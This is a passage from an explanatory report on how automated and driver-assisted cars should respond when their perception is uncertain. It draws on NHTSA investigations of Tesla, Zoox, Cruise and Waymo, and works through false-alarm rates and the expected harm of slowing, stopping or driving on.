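| 5 seconds | 139 m | Stops 20 m short |

A driver who needs 6 seconds to respond, which is well within the range that Eriksson and Stanton measured, would need the alert almost 9 seconds and 244 metres before the obstacle. If fog hides everything beyond 100 metres, the car cannot detect the obstacle that early, so the alert has to come from a monitor that measures the fog.

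Lower speed also makes a late alert more useful. With the same 56 metres left, a driver travelling at 56 km/h would stop 8 metres short of the car, whereas a driver travelling at 100 km/h would hit it at 91 km/h. A driver assistance system could therefore slow down as visibility falls and also warn the driver. But both measures work only if the monitor detects the glare or dust, and in some of these crashes it did not.

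Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

The agency then moved to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers 3,203,754 vehicles and six more recent incidents that may be related. NHTSA wrote in its opening summary that the available data raise concerns about both Tesla's original version of the monitor and its later update. Bloomberg News reported that the analysis could give the agency the basis for a recall.

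A crash rate cannot be calculated from the nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles, because NHTSA's summaries do not include how far these cars drove on FSD in poor visibility. The investigators also believe crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly. They therefore have evidence of how the warnings failed, but not of how often they failed or whether people driving unaided in the same glare would have crashed less.

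### A warning that changed from red to yellow

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a letter containing 24 numbered requests, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In one, the agency asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether Tesla tested how this affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene.

Drivers usually take red to mean danger and yellow to mean caution, and they may not notice a silent message on a screen while looking at the road. Zhang and colleagues' findings on sound and vibration also suggest that drivers would respond more slowly to a silent alert. A mild alert could still make sense as a first step, for instance if the car also slowed and a louder alert followed when the view got worse. A silent alert would be much harder to defend as the only warning before a crash. NHTSA also asked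 for measurements of the time between an obstruction coming into view, its detection and the alert.

NHTSA wrote in the letter that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they were responsible for intervening. It asked Tesla to explain public statements, including a company post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In an earlier letter in the same investigation, NHTSA had raised concerns that Tesla was promoting FSD to drowsy drivers, although the system requires an attentive driver at all times. Drivers who believe the car can handle everything have less reason to be ready, so the 1.5 seconds in the table would be optimistic for them.

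NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records that on 6 August the agency gave Tesla more time for some of the answers due on 12 August. The investigation into the alleged defect was still open in early December, more than two years after it began, and NHTSA had not ordered a recall.

### Stationary on a motorway

Two deaths in October 2025 illustrate the risk of standing still in fast traffic. In the first, a Tesla Model 3 was stationary in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida at about 9:25 in the evening. A lorry driver tried to avoid it but clipped its rear, pushing it into a second lorry, and the Tesla's 43-year-old driver died at the scene (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*). The second death was near Phoenix on 31 October, when a pickup ran into the back of a stationary Model 3 just after three in the morning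 (Lambert, 2026, *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*).

Lambert, a journalist at the news site Electrek, matched both crashes to reports that Tesla filed with NHTSA. In each report, Tesla confirmed that its driver assistance was engaged and gave the car's speed as zero. Tesla blacked out the account of events in the Florida report, and the highway patrol there could not explain why the car had stopped. The weather near Phoenix was clear. Neither case therefore shows that driver assistance made the car stop, or that poor perception played any part.

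The cases do show what can happen to a car that stops in a live lane for any reason. Suppose a driver comes up behind at 100 km/h and recognises the car ahead at 80 metres. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the driver needs 119 metres to stop, so they hit a stationary car at about 71 km/h. If the car ahead is still moving at 56 km/h, the driver only has to slow by 44 km/h. The gap shrinks by about 33 metres before the speeds match, so the cars do not collide.

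A stationary car also meets more traffic than a slow one. If 1,000 vehicles an hour use its lane and it stands there for 20 minutes, about 333 drivers have to notice it in time. If it instead drives at 56 km/h for five minutes to the next exit, while other traffic does 100 km/h, about 37 vehicles catch up with it. If one driver in 10,000 fails to notice, the chance of a collision is about 1 in 30 for the stationary car and 1 in 270 for the slow one. The failure rate is invented and is probably higher for a stationary car, which few people expect on a motorway. However, a queue soon forms behind a stopped car, and later drivers reach the queue instead.

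These figures leave out the risk that the slow car hits something ahead of it. They also change if the car can reach a hard shoulder, where most traffic passes it. The comparison therefore favours a graded response most strongly when the car cannot reach a shoulder, still has a usable view ahead and is near an exit. Brief braking is a much smaller problem than standing still. NHTSA closed its investigation of unexpected braking in Teslas because it found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

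### In the way of fire engines

On a city street, a stopped car is less likely to cause a serious collision because the traffic behind is slower, but it can block people who have to get past. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and rescue services. The agency had documented some robotaxis driving into emergency scenes and others blocking ambulances and firefighters, as Shepardson reports in *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). In late May, local media in Dallas reported that a Waymo car had partly blocked the route of fire engines heading to a burning block of flats.

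A car that has reached its minimal risk condition in a narrow street can block a fire engine as much as a broken-down car can. Because the condition is defined in terms of crash risk, a stop can satisfy the definition and still delay an ambulance. A two-minute delay might do more harm than the stop prevented. Readers cannot judge this from Shepardson's report, which gives neither the length of the delays nor the reasons the cars were there. Some may have stopped because of uncertain perception, while others may have failed to recognise an emergency vehicle.

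A graded response helps here only if it gets the car out of the way, because a car creeping along at 15 km/h still blocks a fire engine behind it. If the car has some view to the side, it could turn into the next street or pull into a gap between parked cars, as a human driver would.

### The Zoox car in the smoke

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox submitted to NHTSA on 16 July, describes how one of its unoccupied robotaxis entered an active fire scene on 20 June 2026. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and firefighters had not yet put out cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A remote worker guided it out in reverse, and the firefighters then placed cones across two of the three lanes.

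Zoox recalled all 105 vehicles running the software because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no other event of this kind. As an interim measure, it strengthened its existing procedures for keeping cars away from active fires, and on 15 July it released software that detects smoke better. The procedures restrict where the fleet can drive, as Waymo's flood controls do, and they work only for fires the operator knows about.

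By the time the car responded, it was among the people and equipment it should have avoided. Stopping ended the risk of driving into a firefighter but left the car inside the scene, where it could impede the crew. It also needed a person's help to leave. If the radio link had failed, the car might have stayed there until somebody came to move it.

Treating the smoke as a limit on the detection range could have produced a milder outcome. Suppose a car approaches at 50 km/h and cannot detect anything beyond the edge of a smoke cloud 60 metres ahead. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 3 m/s², it needs about 46 metres to stop. Under the stopping rule, it therefore has to start slowing within about a second, and it can stop outside the smoke. It could then turn round, or wait without blocking the crew. If it braked at 1 m/s², it would need about 110 metres and would have to detect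 the smoke from further away. As on the flooded road, slowing without stopping would not have been enough.

### Why a late alarm removes the milder options

In both the Tesla and Zoox cases, the response came with little time left. Gentle responses take longer than harsh ones, so a late alarm rules them out first. The table shows how long each response would take in a car travelling at 100 km/h, measured from the moment the response begins.

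| Response | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Leave at an exit 2 km ahead | 72 s | 2,000 m |
| Hand over with 10 seconds' notice | 10 s | 278 m |
| Slow to 56 km/h at 1 m/s² | 12 s | 265 m |
| Stop at 4 m/s² | 7 s | 96 m |
| Stop at 8 m/s² | 3.5 s | 48 m |

If the alarm comes when the car is 100 metres from the danger, only the last two options can stop it in time, and braking at 4 m/s² works only if the car responds almost at once. At 60 metres, only the hardest braking is enough, and on a wet road the tyres may not provide it. The car also cannot wait 10 seconds for a person to take over, so neither a handover nor a gentle slowdown is possible.

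The harsher response shifts the danger to the traffic behind. Suppose a driver follows 28 metres back at the same speed, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s². If the automated car stops at 4 m/s², the follower stops about 5 metres short of it. If it stops at 8 m/s², the follower hits it in less than three seconds, with a speed difference of about 58 km/h. Stops that seem equally safe from inside the automated car can therefore be harmless or dangerous for the driver behind, depending on when the alarm came.

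Slowing early also leaves the car able to stop or hand over later, and makes both easier. If its view fails completely, a car braking at 4 m/s² stops within 35 metres from 60 km/h, compared with 96 metres from 100 km/h. If it asks a person to take over with 10 seconds' notice, it travels 167 metres in that time instead of 278, and the person has to steady a slower car.

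## False alarms and the price of caution

Early alarms leave time for mild responses, but a monitor that has to decide earlier has less evidence and makes more mistakes. A false alarm slows the car even though its perception was good enough, sometimes with other traffic close behind. The drawbacks of this caution depend on how many alarms are false and what happens after each one.

### Why most alarms can be false

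Suppose that once every 100,000 km, a car meets a hazard that would make it crash unless it slowed down. Its monitor catches 90% of these hazards and raises one false alarm every 10,000 km. Over a million km, the monitor catches 9 of 10 hazards and raises 100 false alarms, so only 9 of its 109 alarms, or about 8%, are genuine.

This monitor is good by most standards. It raises one false alarm every 10,000 km, which is 200 hours of driving at an average of 50 km/h. If it checks once a second, that is one false alarm in 720,000 checks. Even if it caught every hazard, the share of alarms that are genuine would rise only to 9%. For half the alarms to be genuine, false alarms would have to be as rare as caught hazards, about one every 111,000 km.

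Tests can hide this effect because they contain far more hazards than ordinary driving. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a backup emergency brake. In trials where something crossed the car's path, the system braked in 26,276 of the 34,663 collisions that braking could have avoided. It also braked in 799 of 71,497 trials that needed no braking. Across these two groups, 97% of the brake commands were needed. If only one crossing in 10,000 on a real road led to an avoidable collision, fewer than 1% of the commands would be needed at the same error rates.

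Warnings in ordinary cars follow this pattern. In *Evaluating the Associations between Forward Collision Warning Severity and Driving Context* (Seaman, Gershon and colleagues, 2022), analysts watched video of more than 2,000 collision warnings from everyday driving and judged a crash both possible and imminent in nine of them. Kass, in *Unnecessary alarms*, uses a looser standard and classes about half of warnings as unnecessary. In those cases the warning was correct according to its algorithm, but the driver hardly responded.

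The share also depends on what the monitor must detect. Suppose it only has to detect when the view is too short for the car's speed, and that this happens once every 1,000 km. With the same 90% detection rate and the same false alarms, 900 of 1,000 alarms per million kilometres are genuine. Such an alarm is correct even on an empty road, because the car could not have stopped in time if someone had been standing there. A monitor that measures fog therefore has an easier task than one that predicts crashes. But most of its correct alarms still prevent no crash, so the drawbacks of each slowdown matter for both kinds of monitor.

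### Unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas

The best field evidence on the effects of false alarms comes from Tesla's driver assistance. From February 2022 to 29 June 2026, NHTSA investigated complaints that 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars braked for no visible reason, which drivers call phantom braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports 25,900 incidents among 695,000 cars after removing duplicates, about one for every 27 cars. Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road, and some of Tesla's data matched its switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

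NHTSA identified no collisions. A calculation helps explain why. If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes as hard as the car in front, the gap shrinks by the speed that car lost multiplied by 1.5 seconds.

| Speed lost by the car ahead | Gap used up |
|---|---|
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 7 m |
| 20 mph (32 km/h) | 13 m |
| 40 mph (64 km/h) | 27 m |
| 70 mph (113 km/h), a full stop | 47 m |

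At 70 mph, a driver following half a second behind has a gap of 16 metres, which is just enough to avoid a collision in a typical Tesla incident. A driver one second behind has 31 metres and would still hit a car that braked to a standstill.

The Tesla drivers usually ended the braking by pressing the accelerator, and none of the cars stopped completely or left its lane. A driverless car has nobody to press the pedal, so it keeps braking until its software discards the false detection. The investigation is therefore good evidence that a brief slowdown rarely causes a crash when an attentive driver cuts it short, but it cannot show how far the cars would have slowed if the drivers had done nothing.

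The count also misses some incidents, because drivers do not report all of them, and Tesla and NHTSA might never have learned of a collision two cars further back. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla had changed the braking software in February and March 2022, which may explain much of the fall. But complaints had also risen with news coverage and the opening of the investigation, so the later numbers may partly reflect fading attention or drivers getting used to the problem. NHTSA stated that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

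### Hard braking with a cyclist behind

Unneeded braking has done more harm in robotaxis. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) covers Cruise, then a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The agency analysed 7,632 hard-braking events and determined that Cruise's vehicles had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or pedestrian. The rate was one crash per 763 events, but the risk per unneeded event may be higher because the total includes necessary braking. For the Teslas, no collisions in 25,900 incidents would suggest a risk below about 1 in 8,600, if the count of collisions is complete.

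Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) explains that the company's vehicles could brake unexpectedly when a road user came up so close behind that the sensors became less precise. They could also brake when the software wrongly predicted that road user's path or wrongly perceived a risk ahead. Cruise told NHTSA that its vehicles braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do.

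Zoox had a similar problem in a smaller fleet of 258 vehicles. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions partly to hard braking by the automated system. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. Zoox's recall stated that the software "may have reacted over-cautiously". According to NHTSA's recall notice (2025), a motorcyclist approaching quickly from behind or a cyclist entering a nearby crossing could trigger the braking.

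The missing override explains only part of the difference from Tesla. All three collisions that prompted the Cruise investigation happened with a safety driver at the wheel. The robotaxis braked hard, often with a cyclist or motorcyclist just behind, and a crash can then happen before anyone reaches the accelerator. Slowing gently gives the rider more time to react.

### Do cautious cars get hit more often?

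Unnecessary braking seems to explain few of the crashes in which other drivers hit Waymo's driverless cars from behind. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), from the newsletter Understanding AI, reviewed 78 crashes of these cars that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 of those 48, the Waymo was standing at a stop sign or traffic light, as any car would. Only a couple followed what may have been phantom braking, and in one of these the car had stopped for a possible emergency vehicle that may not have existed.

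A better test compares how often this happens per mile. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways.

| Rear-end crashes between two vehicles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate relative to humans (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
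| Hit another vehicle from behind | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Was hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |

In rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars are usually the ones hit, because they almost never run into the car ahead. Other drivers hit them 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars. With only 13 such crashes, the true rate could be about the same as for human-driven cars, but a large increase is unlikely. These figures cover all of Waymo's driving, though, so a small number of unneeded slowdowns could be quite dangerous without changing the total much.

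Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked for signs of abrupt braking across all US operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, while human drivers did both equally often. Abrupt braking could produce such a ratio by causing more hits from behind. Jang found no sign of this, because automated vehicles were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles. That check would reveal cars that stopped for no reason, but not cars that were hit while still slowing, which is the more relevant case for a graded response.

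An automated car's caution can also cause crashes between other vehicles. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, Understanding AI reports. The car stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it. More than two minutes after it stopped, an SUV driver trying to pass it collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

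### Moving the threshold

Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the car reacts, but the monitor then misses more hazards. Suppose the monitor from the first example has three settings and the car meets 10 hazards per million kilometres. The table gives the results for each setting over that distance.

| Setting | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | False alarms | Genuine share of alarms |
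|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 9.9 | 0.1 | 500 | 2% |
| Middle | 9 | 1 | 100 | 8% |
| Strict | 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% |

Passengers would like the strict setting most, and its alarms are the most believable. Compared with the middle setting, it avoids 90 false alarms but misses three more hazards, or one for every 30 false alarms avoided. If each false alarm meant hard braking, and one in 763 led to a crash as at Cruise, avoiding those 30 would prevent about 0.04 crashes, too few to justify missing a hazard.

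The sensitive setting catches 0.9 more hazards than the middle one but raises 400 more false alarms, or about 444 for each extra hazard caught. With hard braking, those 444 false alarms would cause about 0.6 crashes, which cancels much of the gain. With slowdowns as harmless as the Tesla figures suggest, they would cause about 0.05 crashes. The best threshold therefore depends on the response, and a graded response can use several. The car could ease off at the sensitive setting and brake hard only at the middle one. The real gain would be smaller than this calculation implies, because a gentle slowdown prevents fewer crashes than hard braking. Using separate thresholds for slowing down and speeding up also makes each false alarm last longer.

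The backup brake in *Corridor-Based Monitoring* acts only after it detects signs of danger in several consecutive scans. This setting kept unneeded braking to 1.1% of harmless crossings but left 24.2% of the avoidable collisions without any braking. *Corridor-Based Monitoring* accepts this because the main driving system should already have dealt with anything that stays visible for several scans, so the same setting would be a poor choice for a car's only protection.

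In its July 2026 letter about poor visibility, NHTSA asked Tesla about this trade-off. It requested a list of every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking or slowdowns in such conditions. For each change, it asked for the number of correct alarms, false alarms, missed detections and cases where the system correctly gave no alarm, along with any trade-offs Tesla observed. It also asked for the thresholds of two versions of the visibility monitor and the dates of and reasons for any adjustments.

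All four counts matter because false alarms can fall when the monitor improves or when engineers move its threshold. Suppose an update cuts false alarms from 100 to 20. If the monitor still catches 90 of 100 real cases of poor visibility, it has improved, perhaps through better training data. If it now catches only 60, engineers have mainly moved the threshold. Complaints about phantom braking would fall in the same way in both cases.

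NHTSA has not published Tesla's answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether tuning against false braking contributed to the nine poor-visibility crashes. The phantom-braking complaints mostly concerned clear, sunny weather, and a different part of the software may have caused them. Tesla may also have had a good reason to raise a threshold. As NHTSA noted in March, Tesla has stated that a new way of processing camera data, called direct photon counting, eliminates the effect of glare. If that holds in real glare, a monitor that ignored glare would raise fewer false alarms without making the car less safe. In its July letter, NHTSA asked whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds because of this change.

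### Learning to ignore warnings

Too many false alarms also make people respond less, or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, tested unreliable warnings using real dashcam clips. In their first experiment, 46 young drivers had to say on which side of the road a hazard was developing, and beeps helped them even when badly timed. Drivers responded about 0.2 seconds faster when the beep came half a second before the hazard than when it came at the hazard's onset. However, every beep in that experiment accompanied a real hazard, and Song and Wolfe note that earlier studies have repeatedly found lower response rates after false alarms.

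Song and Wolfe cite more encouraging evidence from simulator studies, in which drivers braked sooner with warnings than without, even when more than 20% of the warnings were false. They also cite crash statistics in which cars with collision warnings crashed less often. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reported that researchers who checked Honda cars found that drivers had switched off lane departure warnings in two-thirds of them but collision warnings in only one car. The researchers suspected that many lane warnings seemed false because drivers changed lanes without signalling. People may tolerate a warning that is usually wrong if it is rare and the danger is serious.

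How fast people lose trust depends on how many alarms each person gets. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year would get one or two false alarms a year at the middle setting, too few to get into the habit of dismissing them, and seven or eight at the sensitive one. Control-room staff watching 1,000 robotaxis that each cover 300 km a day would get about 30 false alarms and about three genuine ones a day at the middle setting, so they would have far more reason to start dismissing alarms unread.

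An automatic slowdown avoids part of this problem because it works whether or not anyone heeds a warning. But a human driver can still override it by pressing the accelerator. The Tesla drivers were right to do so when their cars braked for shadows. A driver who has often done this may also press the accelerator when the car slows for a pedestrian the driver has not yet noticed.

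## When a graded response is the better choice

Even if only 8% of a monitor's alarms are genuine, a car may be right to slow down for all of them. A needless slowdown usually costs a few seconds, while a car that ignores a genuine alarm may hit someone. The case for slowing down, rather than driving on, stopping or handing over, rests on five premises:

1. A stronger response leads to less harm.
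2. The uncertainty signal is higher when the danger is greater.
3. The car has enough time to respond.
4. Stopping and handing over carry risks of their own.
5. The condition that caused the uncertainty will pass, or the trip will end soon.

### Where the premises fail

Slowing without stopping does not help with some hazards, as when a Waymo car slowed but still entered impassable flood water in San Antonio. Slowing can also create a danger. One lesson from a 2022 Minnesota project on how drivers behaved around a low-speed automated shuttle was that the shuttle should go faster to reduce the risk from overtaking (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2025). Harm may therefore fall as a car slows from 50 to 40 km/h but rise again if it slows to 15 km/h.

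If the uncertainty signal does not track the danger, the strength of a graded response is arbitrary. In one simulated encounter from *AutoAgent0*, the uncertainty warning was too brief to trigger braking. The RSS distance rule and a planner using model predictive control, neither of which needed the warning, avoided the pedestrian. The distance rule did not help with the crossing animals, because the software chose the normal plan, which had a higher score, over the rule's request to brake.

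Driving cautiously all the time, without an uncertainty signal, can slow a car and still give little protection against missed detections. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025) trained a simulated driver by trial and error with faulty perception and no such signal. It drove more slowly in every condition, even when its perception was intact, and with intact perception it finished only about 70% of its runs. When it could not perceive a vehicle ahead, it either hit one or waited until time ran out.

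When an alarm comes late, there is no time for a gentle response and sometimes not enough for a hard one. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) covered 1,165 combinations of speed and time to collision. An emergency stop avoided 45% of the collisions overall but none above about 56 km/h. Steering away avoided 81% overall, with more than 90% avoided at 30 to 36 km/h but only about 35% at 72 km/h. A car that has already slowed when the emergency begins therefore has more ways to avoid a collision, which is a reason to respond early to weak signals.

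Stopping sometimes carries almost no risk. On a quiet street with a free space at the kerb, a car with uncertain perception has little reason to keep driving. In *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, Beyerer, Doll and colleagues designed a braking system that still works when a car's electronics fail completely. They expect full braking to be safest at low speed in a city on a dry road, and gentler or later braking to be safer on a wet road, with another vehicle close behind or on a railway crossing.

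A stop that is harmless for one car can cause trouble when a whole fleet stops. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several automated cars pulled over as a safety response and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Fog or heavy rain can affect every car in a district at the same time, so an operator has to account for the risk of many cars stopping at once.

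*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons why a vehicle might have to stop, and some of these conditions do not pass. A local fog bank or a burst of heavy rain may be over in minutes, but a broken sensor stays broken until it is repaired, and worn lane markings may continue for the whole route. Slowing for a broken sensor only postpones the decision to stop, which makes sense if the car is five minutes from its destination or from a good place to park.

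### Comparing the expected harm

The premises can hold to different degrees, so the table puts numbers on them. It uses invented units of harm, and a car that drives on into a real hazard causes 100 units. The probability that the alarm is genuine is *p*.

| Response | Harm if the hazard is real | Harm if it is not | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 100 | 0 | 100*p* |
| Slow down | 30 | 1 | 1 + 29*p* |
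| Stop | 5 | 10 | 10 − 5*p* |

Slowing has a lower expected harm than driving on when 1 + 29*p* is less than 100*p*, which is true for *p* above about 1.4%. It has a lower expected harm than stopping when 1 + 29*p* is less than 10 − 5*p*, which is true for *p* below about 26%. At 8%, the expected harm is 8 for driving on, 3.3 for slowing and 9.6 for stopping, so slowing is the best of the three responses even though the alarm is wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

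The result depends heavily on the situation. When slowing does not reduce the harm from a hazard, the harm of slowing is 100 if the hazard is real and 1 if it is not. Slowing is then never the best response, and stopping is best once the probability that the hazard is real reaches about 10%. The next table gives this case and three others.

| Situation | What changes in the units | Drive on | Slow down | Stop |
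|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | Nothing | Below 1.4% | 1.4% to 26% | Above 26% |
| Person whom perception never detects | Slowing reduces the harm only to 64 | Below 2.7% | 2.7% to 13% | Above 13% |
| Deep water | Slowing does not reduce the harm | Below 9.5% | Never | Above 9.5% |
| Empty lay-by next to the car | A needless stop costs 1 | Below 1% | Never | Above 1% |
| Live motorway lane | Stopping costs 30 more in either case | Below 1.4% | Above 1.4% | Never |

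The figure of 64 is based on the assumption that harm is proportional to impact energy, with the car hitting the person at 40 km/h instead of 50. Even with this modest benefit, slowing is the best choice over a useful range of probabilities that the hazard is real. With the other figures unchanged, some range would remain as long as slowing removed about a tenth of the harm. The last two rows show how much the choice depends on where the car could stop. If there is a lay-by beside it, the car should pull in for almost any alarm, but in a live lane it should keep moving even if the hazard is certainly real.

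A graded response is worth having when the signal separates alarms that are more likely to be genuine from those that are less likely. If every alarm has the same 8% chance of being genuine, the best policy is a fixed slowdown. Suppose instead that 60 of 100 alarms have a 1% chance, 30 have a 10% chance and 10 have a 44% chance, which also averages 8%. Slowing for all of them causes an expected harm of 332, while driving on for the weakest alarms, slowing for the middle ones and stopping for the strongest causes 255. If the signal reverses the order, so that the car stops for the alarms least likely to be genuine and drives on for the most likely, the expected harm is 1,154, which is worse than stopping for every alarm (960) or ignoring them all (800). Engineers who cannot show that the signal ranks danger correctly should therefore choose the fixed slowdown.

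The units are the weakest part of the comparison. Nobody has measured how much worse a missed hazard is than a needless stop on a given road, and *p* is hard to estimate for rare events. The range in the first row is wide enough to allow for moderate errors, but some of the other ranges are not.

### Slowing to find out more

The comparison treats slowing as a final decision, but a car that has slowed can still stop a few seconds later, when its sensors have gathered more data. Suppose a car at 50 km/h detects a possible obstacle 60 metres ahead. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 5 m/s², it has 1.9 seconds to decide whether to stop if it holds its speed. If it immediately starts slowing at 1 m/s², it has 3.0 seconds. If it slows at 2 m/s² instead, it will stop after 48 metres without braking harder, so it can keep observing the obstacle until then.

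New readings change the probability that the hazard is real. Suppose that probability starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and a clear reading is four times as likely when the road is clear as when it is blocked. Each clear reading then divides the odds by four.

| Clear readings so far | Probability that the hazard is real | Best response in the original example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | Slow down |
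| 1 | 5.9% | Stay slow |
| 2 | 1.5% | Stay slow |
| 3 | 0.4% | Return to normal speed |

If the first reading instead indicates a blocked road just as strongly, the probability of a blockage rises to 50% and the car should stop. This calculation assumes the readings are independent, so the car may need to take them from different sensors or angles.

Korchi and Waga (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, tested a rule of this type on a simulated robot in a grid of free and blocked cells. The robot scans the cells it is about to enter and moves once it has accumulated enough evidence that they are free. This robot and one that always makes four scans both completed all 324 test missions without a collision, but the sequential rule needed about 123 scans per mission instead of 224. With only 324 missions, the true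 collision rate could still be almost 1%. The obstacles also never moved, and a robot can stand still while it scans, whereas a car on a road gets closer to an obstacle with each scan.

The number of measurements a vehicle needs can also set its speed directly. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* describes two ways for a robot to take enough measurements before it reaches a possible danger. It can repeatedly move a little, stop and measure, which looks unnatural, or it can drive slowly enough to take the measurements on the way. The robot's vision-language model took about 3 seconds per answer. At 0.35 m/s the robot moved about a metre in that time, so it got at least three answers in 4 metres. A car that needed five separate measurements within 20 metres, half a second apart, would have to drive at no more than 29 km/h.

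*FLAP* (2026), a planner for robots that navigate without a prior map, trades off looking against slowing down in a single optimisation to avoid both blanket speed limits and late detection.

The value of the delay depends on how well the second look separates real hazards from false alarms. Assume that a second look at lower speed confirms 90% of real hazards in time to stop and clears 90% of false alarms, and that stopping after a slowdown adds one unit of harm compared with stopping at once. At a 20% chance of a real hazard, the expected harm is 3.3, compared with 6.8 for slowing without a second look and 9 for an immediate stop. If the second look is no better than a coin toss, the expected harm is 8.4, which is worse than just slowing down. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) adds that the observation must still be valid when the vehicle acts on it. A gap in oncoming traffic that the car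 confirmed four seconds ago may have closed.

In 2012, Reschka and colleagues described a similar sequence for Leonie. If the software's reaction time became too long, the car could drive more slowly until it recovered, or make an emergency stop if necessary.

### How long a car may stay slow

When a car slows for fog, the fog's duration is unknown. If driving slowly adds half a unit of expected harm per minute and stopping adds 10 units, stopping at once is better when the fog lasts more than 20 minutes, and driving on slowly is better when it lasts less. The car can drive slowly for 20 minutes, by which point this has added as much expected harm as a stop would, and then stop if the fog persists. This never leads to more than twice the expected harm of the best choice made with the duration known in advance. The rule assumes that stopping later is no more dangerous, which may not hold once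 the car has passed a safe place to stop, so a car that reaches a good lay-by after 17 minutes should use it.

After a fault, the limit on further driving depends on what could fail next. Kröger and Brettin's example of reduced performance is a car that has lost its backup power supply. If the remaining supply fails once in 10,000 hours on average and the designers accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing it before the car has parked, the car may drive for only 6 more minutes. Some power-steering and braking systems in ordinary cars already have a time-limited degraded mode, according to *The Safe State* (2015), a talk by the software supplier Elektrobit.

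Rules for automated vehicles are much more specific about leaving a stop than about continuing to drive in a reduced state. Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin report that ISO 23793-1 always requires human involvement before the vehicle resumes driving. They found that the handling of partial failures is unspecified. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a June 2026 proposal would have manufacturers describe how a feature responds to failures, including by fallback operation or the removal of functions. The summary mentions no time limit.

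The terminology is also unclear. Stolte and colleagues found that some authors expect a "fail-operational" system to keep working only until it reaches a defined safe state, while others expect it to continue normally. A car could therefore meet the first definition by driving slowly for two minutes to reach a safe state, but it would have to finish the trip to meet the second.

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) sets a condition instead of a time limit. A vehicle may complete its trip after some failures, possibly at a lower speed or only on certain types of road, but it must be able to make a controlled stop at every point. It also lists situations that call for stopping in the lane, such as a large-scale conflict between redundant sensors, sudden white-out or a flooded road. A car in a reduced mode needs both a time limit and a condition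 like this, because it can lose its view of the road in the first minute and a fault can persist for an hour.

### The case for on-off rules

An on-off rule, under which the car either drives normally or carries out one fixed fallback, is easier to verify. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain why gradual control is difficult. One gradual design blends the commands of a high-performance controller and a trusted one:

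command = (1 − *σ*) × high-performance command + *σ* × trusted command,

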